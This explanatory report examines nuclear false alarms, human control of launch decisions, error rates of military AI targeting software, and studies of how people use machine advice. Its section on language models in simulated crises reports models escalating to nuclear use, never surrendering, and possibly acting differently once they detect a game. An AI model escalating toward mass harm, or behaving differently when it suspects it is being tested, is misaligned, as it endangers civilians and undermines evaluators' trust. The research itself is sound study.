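- In June 1980 the chip failed.

Marsh writes that in all six cases the sensor site detected no launch. This can't be right for October 1979, when the radar raised the alarm, or for March 1980, when missiles were launched. Her rate of one false alarm a year therefore combines sensor errors, computer errors and a correct detection of a harmless exercise.

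The counts are also incomplete. The false alarms of 28 May and 6 June 1980 don't appear in the last column because officers resolved them at a lower level. Before June 1980, nobody kept records of false data caused by computers or communications equipment, though NORAD thought it happened two or three times a year. The zeros after 1980 partly reflect a new practice. If the sensor site hadn't confirmed a launch, the commander would probably look for a fault before calling a threat assessment conference. There is no comparable Soviet series.

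Estimates of the danger vary greatly depending on which column they use. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to estimate that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by two of the same authors for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although officers normally resolved these before a higher authority had to decide. The 8% figure for a 30-day crisis comes from the last column instead. Both figures are estimates, because no one has counted false alarms during a real nuclear crisis with these systems.

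### When doubt is right

If an attack is very unlikely, almost every alarm is false, for the same reason that most of the airfield battery's alarms were false. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack was one in 1,000 each year, the system would certainly have detected it, and serious false alarms occurred at the recorded rate of six in seven years. About one serious alarm in 860 would then be real, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would nearly always be right.

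This advice stops working in a crisis. If the chance of an attack during a tense 30 days were 10%, an alarm from the same sensors with the same fault rate would have about a 59% chance of being real. An officer who doubted it would be wrong more often than right, unless something in the alarm itself showed it was false. The attack percentages are invented, but a higher chance of attack does make an alarm more likely to be real, so a habit of scepticism learned in peacetime is not enough in a crisis.

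The details of an alarm can help officers judge whether it is false. Petrov thought that five missiles were too few for a first strike, and the American officers saw numbers that changed at random. These were good reasons for doubt, although Petrov's would have misled him if the Americans had begun with a small strike on the Soviet leadership.

### What Petrov's decision proves

People often cite Petrov as proof that a person must stay in charge, and his case partly supports that view. He correctly judged that the satellite alarm was false, using a consideration that nobody had programmed into the system. A computer that passed every satellite alarm straight to the missile forces would have been disastrous.

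But no one proposed such a computer, and a fairer comparison would be with a program that waited for radar to confirm the launches. That program would also not have launched in 1983 or in either American computer failure, because radar detected no missiles in any of those cases. It might have failed in 1995, when the radar had detected a real object. In the American cases, a second set of sensors, as much as human intuition, gave people grounds for doubt.

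One success is also weak evidence of how often people would succeed. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem with the Norwegian rocket, the only case they knew of in which mistaken signs of attack had reached a country's leaders. They began by treating every probability of a launch, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, then adjusted for the one time leaders held back. The resulting estimates average one in three, but a single case of restraint is compatible even with a launch probability of 70%. They had no cases from a crisis, so they kept the full range of 0 to 100% for that situation.

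Nobody knows whether Petrov or anyone else would have recognised a real attack in time, because there has never been one. A duty officer who doubted every alarm would so far have the same record as one with excellent judgement, and so would a program that labelled every alarm false. The known cases are also a selective sample, but in the opposite way to the list of aircraft shot down by mistake. If someone had believed a nuclear false alarm and fired, there might be nobody left to record it, so the fact that every known alarm ended well is weaker evidence than it looks.

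Petrov said that he was an engineer and that other officers on the rota were professional soldiers trained to follow instructions. If he was right, the outcome depended partly on who was on duty.

### Promises of human control

Several governments have since promised that people will keep control of nuclear launches. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement China had made with the United States.

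The American wording is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision itself, because "informing" a decision includes the work that NORAD's officers did in 1980. A state could comply with the Lima statement while software alone judged whether an attack was under way. The leader who gave the order would then have only the software's judgment to rely on.

A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it didn't pass. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 contains a weaker statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by a large majority. The United States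 and Russia voted against it, although the United States already had a policy of human control.

None of these texts is a treaty, and Russia is not a party to the American or the Chinese commitment. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a borderline case for such a commitment. Soviet engineers built the system in the 1980s to allow a semi-automatic strike if, for example, nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership was lost. A few officers in a deep bunker would then launch rockets that transmitted launch orders to the missiles in their silos. These officers were humans in the loop, but they would have known almost nothing except that certain conditions had been met.

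A promise to keep a person in the loop doesn't give that person more time to decide. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) proposes taking American land-based missiles off high alert and removing rapid-launch options from the war plans, whether or not Russia does the same. A president who had no option to launch within minutes could wait to see whether any warheads landed. Defenders of rapid launch reply that an enemy might then be more tempted to attack the silos first. That objection concerns deterrence, but the proposal has an advantage over human judgement in preventing launches on false alarms, because it doesn't depend on who is on duty.

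### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how large language models behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a model play eight fictional nations at once for 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose from actions ranging from negotiation to a full nuclear attack. The researchers repeated this with five models and three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that would be unsuitable for a command post because it lacked the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

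Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

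The deadline result is troubling because real nuclear decisions also have deadlines. Still, 21 games is a small sample, developers have since replaced these models, and a model that detects it is in a game may treat nuclear weapons like any other move. Neither study had people play the same games under the same rules, so the 95% can't be compared with a human figure.

The simulations also tested a different decision from Petrov's. The models had to decide how far to escalate against an opponent whose moves were real within the game, whereas Petrov had to decide whether the five missiles reported by a satellite system were real. A model could be reckless in Payne's games and very good at recognizing a false alarm caused by a faulty chip, or the reverse.

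## Measured error rates of people and machines

Armed forces rarely publish how often their crews or their software pick the wrong target. People arguing about autonomous weapons often cite two other percentages, but neither is a rate of mistaken attacks. Friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel's targeting program Lavender was reportedly 90% accurate in Gaza, measured as a share of names on a list. These figures therefore don't show that soldiers err in 24% of cases and software in 10%.

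### Friendly fire in 1991

*Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, reports that American weapons killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. The percentage for the same war is very different with other denominators.

| What is counted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 Americans killed by friendly fire | 148 American combat deaths | 24% |
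| About 105 Americans killed or wounded by friendly fire | 615 Americans killed or wounded | 17% |
| 35 Americans killed by friendly fire | At least 20,000 enemy dead | Under 0.2% |

The 17% figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*, and the comparison with enemy dead comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the 1993 study.

Because the 24% is a share of American deaths, it rises when the enemy kills fewer Americans. If there had been ten times as many other combat deaths (1,130 instead of 113), the share would have been 3%, even though American crews would have been no better at identifying targets. Military writers had long put friendly fire at about 2% of casualties, which made 1991 look like a disaster. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks the old figure was far too low, because medical records from earlier wars suggest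 12% or more wherever the data are good. Mistakes were also harder to overlook in 1991, because only American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a trace of uranium on whatever they hit.

Some analysts prefer to compare the dozens of mistaken American attacks with the tens of thousands of proper attacks on enemy targets. This ratio, very roughly one in a thousand, is much closer to an error rate, but it still omits attacks on civilians and cases where crews spared enemies they mistook for friends.

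The study also breaks down the causes of 58 earlier incidents in which troops fired directly at their own side, in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Poor coordination caused 45%, misidentification 26% and inexperience 19%, with the rest unknown. A machine that never misidentified anything could prevent many more than 26% of such incidents, because that figure depends on which mistake in a chain the investigators chose to call the cause. Two units that run into each other through poor coordination, for example, open fire only if at least one fails to recognise the other. In one computer simulation of land combat, friendly fire disappeared either if troops had perfect identification or if they knew exactly where every friendly unit was.

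### How well people identify targets

Early in the Second World War, a British investigation found that only a fifth of the bomber crews who reported attacking their assigned targets had dropped their bombs within five miles of them. This may be the worst human accuracy figure on record, but it mostly measures navigation at night with poor instruments. Satellite navigation has since removed most of that problem without taking the decision away from the crew.

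Knowledge of the wider battle can also mislead people, although they are supposed to use it better than machines do. In 1991 some American armoured personnel carriers got lost and drove across the general direction of the advance, so other Americans assumed the carriers were Iraqi.

Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents, which found that the vast majority resulted from human error. CNA found that about half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. Both figures are shares of the attacks that went wrong, so, like the list of mistaken shootdowns, they don't give an error rate without the total number of attacks.

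The Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 are a rare case in which the number of chances for error is roughly known. According to Brookings, a Pentagon advisory board counted 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of fighting, and nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in that time, or one for every 20,500 sorties. The true rate was higher, because many of those flights never came within a battery's range. The rate also combines the errors of crews and computers. A classifier that mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real attacks, so identification had to be extremely good to avoid more losses.

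Researchers can count every decision in a laboratory experiment, but they usually run these experiments to study how people respond to a machine's help. In an experiment published in 2026 as *What is Human in Judgment?*, West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft. In some versions of the task, participants could not work out the right answer, because the researchers mainly wanted to see who would follow an AI system's advice. An overall score would therefore partly measure how hard the researchers had made the task.

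*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) distinguishes two ways of missing an enemy in an image: search errors, in which the observer never looks directly at the target, and recognition errors, in which the observer looks directly at it but mistakes it for a friend. Software that scans the whole image might prevent search errors, but it must be able to tell friend from enemy to prevent recognition errors. In the paper's experiment, a detector reduced the observers' false alarms, but the better observers made as many recognition errors as before.

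### What a detector's score measures

Engineers who test recognition software usually report two quantities, which Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, define as follows:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all real objects in the images

Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks, and a program marks 80 objects as tanks, 72 of them correctly. Its precision is 72 ÷ 80, or 90%, and its recall is 72 ÷ 100, or 72%. A seller could call the program 90% accurate even though it missed 28 of the tanks.

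Both numbers also depend on a threshold, as the battery's alarms did. The program attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each detection, and its users decide how high the score must be before a detection counts. To avoid picking one threshold, engineers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, which they call average precision. A perfect detector scores 100%.

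Testers must also decide what counts as a correct detection. A person first draws a box around each real object, and the program then draws its own. The testers divide the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover. If the program's box is the right size but a third of its width too far to the left, the result is 0.5. Some tests count that as correct, and others require 0.75. Karlson and colleagues scored one detector on the same images under both rules, and its average precision was about 91% with the 0.5 threshold and 76% with the 0.75 threshold.

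If the detector draws its box slightly to the left of a tank, an analyst will still find the tank, but a gun that aims at the centre of the box may miss. With the detector connected to a simulated gun turret, misplaced boxes were a significant source of aiming error, even against stationary targets.

### Why "90% accurate" is not a rate of wrongful attack

"Accuracy" sometimes means the share of all objects that a program labels correctly, which is different from both precision and recall. Suppose three programs each examine 1,000 objects, of which 200 are lawful targets and 800 are harmless. Each labels 900 correctly, so each is 90% accurate.

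| Program | Lawful targets flagged, of 200 | Harmless objects flagged, of 800 | Harmless share of everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Middling | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Eager | 200 | 100 | 33% |

The first and third programs have the same overall accuracy, but an army that attacked everything its program flagged would make no wrongful attacks with the first and 100 with the third.

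Armies don't attack everything they flag as a target. A person may reject the target, or it may move, and if they do attack, the weapon may miss. An attack on a correctly labeled target can still be unlawful, for example if the expected harm to nearby civilians is excessive. Estimating the rate of wrongful attacks from labeling accuracy would require knowing how many flagged objects people attacked, how many mislabeled ones they rejected first, and who else was nearby.

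The 90% figure reported for the Israeli army's Lavender program shows how much information about an error rate can be missing. In 2024 +972 Magazine reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the army approved wide use of the program after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and describes the system as a database. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that ranks people by how likely it judges them to be fighters, and notes that most of what outsiders know about it comes from reporters' interviews.

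If the figure is right, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people on such a list would have no affiliation with Hamas, which is a precision of about 90 percent. The figure doesn't measure how many fighters the program missed, or how many relatives and neighbours a strike on a correctly identified fighter might kill. It also doesn't show whether the other 9,000 people were lawful targets, since an affiliated person might be a clerk.

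The check may also have been wrong. Nobody can see from phone records that a man is a fighter the way they can see a tank in a clear photograph, so the staff who checked the selections had to make their own inference, perhaps from the same intelligence. If one in ten of the names they confirmed was wrong, and every name they rejected was rightly rejected, the real precision would be 81%. A program trained on an intelligence agency's guesses will learn to reproduce them, and it will score well when tested against more of the same guesses.

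### From the test to the field

Even a well-defined score applies only to conditions like those of the test. In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. On data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

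The program's confidence was 90% while three in four of its answers were wrong. People sometimes misreport this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. High confidence in wrong answers is more worrying than a simple drop in accuracy, because users often rely on confidence to decide when to distrust a program. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, would hold fire if certainty were below a set threshold. With a threshold of 85%, this program's wrong answers would have passed. Simpson blamed the training data and didn't think the Air Force should give up on such software. His figure is rough and comes from a single experimental program.

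Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the software used in Iran, has had similar trouble since it began in 2017. A week into its first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Jack Shanahan, the project's director, told reporters that the first five days of a deployment were important for adjusting the algorithm, because a real location might have more scrub or fewer buildings than the training videos, or animals that hadn't appeared in them (IBTimes UK).

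The software worked less well for analysts in Somalia than the 80% figure might suggest. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, explains that the software processed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. At 25 frames a second, an algorithm that found an object in 80% of frames would miss it in five frames every second. The software also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it. After a specialist helped them adjust it, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Neither result is a good guide to the software's average performance.

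When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American algorithms weren't suited to the country, to snow or to tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the Americans gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the software overnight, partly on images of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, until it began to detect objects. A fall in accuracy in a new place can therefore be temporary, but recovery requires enough new images and time to label them, and neither is available during the software's first battle there.

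ARI likewise notes that a model trained on overhead images of Houston wouldn't perform well over Russia or Germany. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are also much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, whom a self-driving car company can photograph in any weather and from every side. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, which help only if they resemble the real thing. An enemy who learns how the software identifies launchers can also disguise them or put out decoys.

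People also become less accurate in situations they haven't trained for. After 1991 the US Army began including occasional stray friendly vehicles in its exercises, because soldiers who had met only enemies in training had little practice in holding fire. A person may at least notice when something is unfamiliar, though the pilots who mistook two Black Hawks for Hinds in 1994 did not.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

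The war with Iran produced many new figures about AI targeting, nearly all about speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. In an earlier series of exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson saying that large language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, while the military's ability to cross-check targets was quietly eroding.

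CSIS asserts that this speed doesn't have to reduce the quality of judgement, but gives no accuracy figure from before or after. In 2024 the deputy commander of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA, a defence association. This is the closest thing to an official grade, but it isn't clear whether he was grading Maven's accuracy or its general usefulness.

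Recognition software on board drones seems to lag behind the recognition software analysts use. Manson told Bateman that it had not been successful on the autonomous drones she investigated. Algorithms given large amounts of data from the Pacific could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the project suffered from late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting, companies that preferred their own algorithms and the difficulty of fitting the software to different drones. Planners told her they might accept weaker recognition at sea in wartime. If civilian ships had been warned to leave an area, almost anything still there would be hostile, and the software would only need to detect that something was there. This reasoning about base rates is sound if the civilians have left and the Americans keep their own ships out of the area.

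The loss of three American F-15s to friendly fire over Kuwait can't yet be counted as a human or a machine error. Early reports differed on whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Kuwaiti Patriot battery shot them down, and New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) pointed out that the fault might lie with the crew, the software or both.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

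In 2026 the reliability of AI in weapons became the subject of a contract dispute. Anthropic had supplied its language model, Claude, to the Pentagon for use within Maven. The company's terms restricted using Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded that a new contract drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court.

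Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. According to Bateman and Manson, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that language models were not ready for such weapons and needed more testing. The company did not object to all military use, since Claude was already helping American forces choose and plan strikes.

The Pentagon's case was mostly about who should decide. It held that a supplier's red lines must not limit lawful military operations. Its policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Manson says the negotiations ended up being partly about the word "appropriate". The Pentagon could fairly add that its officials review particular weapons before fielding them, whereas a contract bans a whole class in advance, including weapons that might pass their tests.

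The law of armed conflict requires feasible precautions but sets no maximum error rate, so a weapon could be lawful to use and still be wrong more often than a good crew. The reliability of an internal review depends on the tests behind it. Manson describes a test in which an autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it, capsized the towing boat and headed for that boat's captain in the water. The autonomous boat's software wasn't Claude, but the accident is a reason to want test results before trusting either side's assurances.

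Neither account of the dispute includes an error rate for Claude in a weapon. Figures for Maven's image recognition don't apply to Claude, because different software does that work. By Manson's account, the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision rather than find targets in images. Anthropic was therefore asking for evidence that a language model could do a job nobody had publicly shown it doing. The lack of a public demonstration supports caution, but it doesn't show how the model would perform.

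### People and machines on the same task

The Air Force has run one series of tests in which people and AI tools did the same planning task, proposing ways to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. After the first test, in the summer of 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025), making the AI tools about 400 times faster per plan. Some of the AI plans were unworkable, and *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, says the algorithms could still propose nonsensical options. Someone then has to find the good plans among the bad, which reduces the time saved. Because the targets were given, the tests didn't measure whether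 people or machines choose the right ones.

In the one published pair of figures on identification, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, and analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises that report, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that it did worse elsewhere. Air Force general Mike Holmes similarly said, about two years after the Pentagon began using AI on the battlefield, that the algorithms were not yet as reliable as teams of people (Weisgerber, in *The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own — Yet*). Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) still says that algorithms can surpass people in scale "but not necessarily in accuracy".

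The analysts were clearly better on these figures, missing or mislabelling 16 objects in 100, compared with 40 for the software. But the summary doesn't give the number of images, the kinds of object, the time allowed or the number of false alarms. An analyst who found 84% of real launchers but marked many farm trucks as launchers might be more dangerous than software that found 60% and made no such mistakes. The software has also changed since 2024, and CSIS describes the change as dramatic, so the gap may have closed or reversed.

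The comparison covers only images that people had time to examine. CSIS quotes a satellite company's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Suppose a day's images show 1,000 launchers, and analysts have time to review only a tenth of the images, which show 100 of the launchers. They would find 84 of those. Software with Maven's 60% detection rate would review all the images and find 600, about seven times as many, but it would also mistake an unknown number of other objects, such as farm trucks, for launchers.

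## Whether a human check catches machine errors

Software that searches more images than any team of analysts will also mistake more farm trucks for launchers. The usual safeguard is a person who checks each proposed target before anyone fires. The number of mistakes this prevents depends on whether the person judges each target independently or mostly accepts what the software proposes.

### What a check saves and what it costs

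Suppose a battery's software wrongly proposes attacking 2% of harmless tracks. If the operator judges independently and approves one in ten of these wrong proposals, the battery attacks 0.2% of harmless tracks. If the operator follows the software and approves eight in ten, it attacks 1.6%. Both operators are formally in the loop, but the second allows eight times as many wrong attacks.

A check also stops some correct attacks. The table adds 100 hostile tracks, and the software proposes attacking 95 of them. Under the table's assumptions, the independent operator rejects one in ten of these correct proposals, and the deferential operator rejects one in fifty.

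| | Harmless tracks attacked, of 10,000 | Hostile tracks missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 | 5 |
| Independent operator | 20 | about 15 |
| Deferential operator | 160 | about 7 |

The independent operator prevents 180 wrong attacks and lets nine or ten more hostile tracks through. That is probably a good tradeoff when nearly everything in the sky is civilian. In a raid with 1,000 hostile tracks, she would let 95 more through, and some of them could hit the base she is defending.

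Checking also takes time. In this example the software makes 295 proposals, and one operator spending 30 seconds on each would need about two and a half hours. If they all arrived within an hour, she would have 12 seconds for each and might well start to behave like the deferential operator.

### When either can forbid an attack

A machine can also check the person. Devitt and colleagues propose software that may forbid an attack but never order one. It would look for protected objects, such as a tent with a red cross, and for signs of surrender. In trials, a classifier identified a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle.

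An attack then goes ahead only if neither the person nor the machine objects.

| Person | Machine | If the object is protected | If the target is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No objection | Wrongful attack | Correct attack |
| Attack | Forbids | Machine catches the person's mistake | Machine blocks a correct attack |
| Hold | No objection | Person avoids an attack the machine would have allowed | Person misses a lawful target |
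| Hold | Forbids | Correct restraint | Both miss a lawful target |

Suppose the person would wrongly attack 5% of protected objects and the machine fails to recognise 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly attack 1%. If the machine fails to recognise every object that fools the person, the rate stays at 5%.

Devitt and colleagues call the software a safety net because it doesn't replace anything the person would do anyway. This is true only if people remain as careful as before. If they came to rely on the software and approved attacks on 25% of protected objects, the combined rate would be 25% × 20%, or 5%, the same as without the software.

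Devitt and colleagues think that software able to veto an attack might have saved medical workers in Yemen, where Saudi-led forces attacked hospitals that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. Software that used the same infrared sensor as the pilot could also miss the emblem, but it would have a much better chance of identifying the hospitals if it also checked the reported locations. An enemy could exploit the veto by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, and Devitt and colleagues think this may call for new rules against such deception.

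### How much the person determines

A record of approvals doesn't reveal how much the person contributed to the result. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to measure this. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share of an outcome as:

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon fires, Y is the machine's label ("target" or "not a target"), and H is entropy, which measures in bits how hard something is to predict. H(Z) is the uncertainty about firing before we know the label, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. In the model, this remaining uncertainty can come only from the person.

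Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets. The operator's share of the decision is the fraction of the uncertainty about whether she fires that remains once we know the label. If she always follows the label, her share is zero. If she ignores it, her share is 100%. If she overrides one label in ten, equally often in each direction, 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so her share is 47%. If she overrides one in a hundred, it is 8%.

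Douer and Meyer then calculate what the share would be if the operator made the best possible use of the machine. They describe the skill of both operator and machine by sensitivity, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the bell curves for targets and harmless objects. In their weapon example, one object in five is a target.

- If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the human share falls below 20%. At more than three times, it is close to zero.
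- If the two are equally good, the share is about 40 to 60% when both are skilled and 60 to 80% when both are poor.
- If the person and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently, the share can rise to 40 or 50% even when the machine is three times as sensitive, because its recommendations no longer fit the person's aims.

They also find that a rule requiring approval and a rule allowing only a veto can produce the same share, because the person chooses whether to fire under either rule. But the model leaves out time. If an operator is distracted for ten seconds, the approval rule prevents the shot, while the veto rule permits it.

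The share measures how much the operator influences the result, not whether that influence helps. An operator who overrode one label in ten at random would also score 47%, though she would mostly be adding mistakes to a good machine's output. A low share can also be appropriate, since an operator whose machine is far better than she is should usually follow it. The model is most useful for identifying designs in which the person has almost no influence on the result, even if the manual describes a larger role.

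### Aircraft and advisers

Military experiments on how people use a machine's advice are scarce. One of the largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

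Participants usually received advice after giving an answer, and could follow or ignore it. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong and whether to attribute it to an AI or a human analyst. They described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. This fits the researchers' theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, though the differences are small.

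A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants were poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to consider advice, but they can't reliably catch its errors.

The researchers behind *What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time, against 18% for the comparison group. These rates allow for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and practice scores. (The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, also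 count rounds in which the AI was right.)

Both groups look much more like the independent operator, who approves one wrong proposal in ten, than the deferential one. But the 8% excludes cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to it. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator at a console usually sees the machine's label first and has no earlier answer to defend. Real crews could therefore be considerably more deferential. Having operators identify a track before the label appears, when there is time, might help, but neither experiment compared the two orders.

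The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. An army would want the cadets' response if the description were accurate, but in the experiment, advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as the others.

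West Point cadets may have done better because the academy teaches them about AI, but the study can't establish this. They took the test three years after the comparison group, when AI was much more familiar, and people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm and the person trusts it and doesn't look.

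### Worse than the machine alone

Experiments outside the military allow a broader comparison. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks included medical diagnosis and spotting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

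The results use Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
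| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but adding a person to a better AI usually made the results worse. In one set of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

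The experiments varied widely, and none of these averages predicts how a missile crew would perform. Most of the AI systems tested are also several years old. If machines have since become better than people at more tasks, the −0.54 figure may now be more relevant to many of those tasks.

Overall accuracy can also be the wrong measure for a weapon, because it doesn't show how much harm each mistake causes. Suppose software proposes attacking ten airliners and 950 of 1,000 missiles, so it makes 60 mistakes. An operator then rejects nine of the ten wrong proposals and 95 of the 950 correct ones, leaving one wrong attack and 145 missed missiles. Total mistakes rise from 60 to 146, but nine airliners survive. Whether the check is worth having depends on what the extra 95 missiles would hit.

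### Distrust of a correct machine

People can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their model on 60 students in a simulated factory. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. Defective and intact items overlapped in length, so nobody could always be right, and the researchers set the amount of overlap to control how well each student could judge alone. Each student completed 100 trials with a weak machine and 100 with a strong one, and learned after each trial whether their answer was correct.

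| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Best human share | Actual human share | Sensitivity together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

When the weaker students worked with the strong machine, their judgment should have determined 12% of the outcome but determined 46%. Together, student and machine had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so these students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. When a strong student worked with a strong machine, the pair did better than either could alone.

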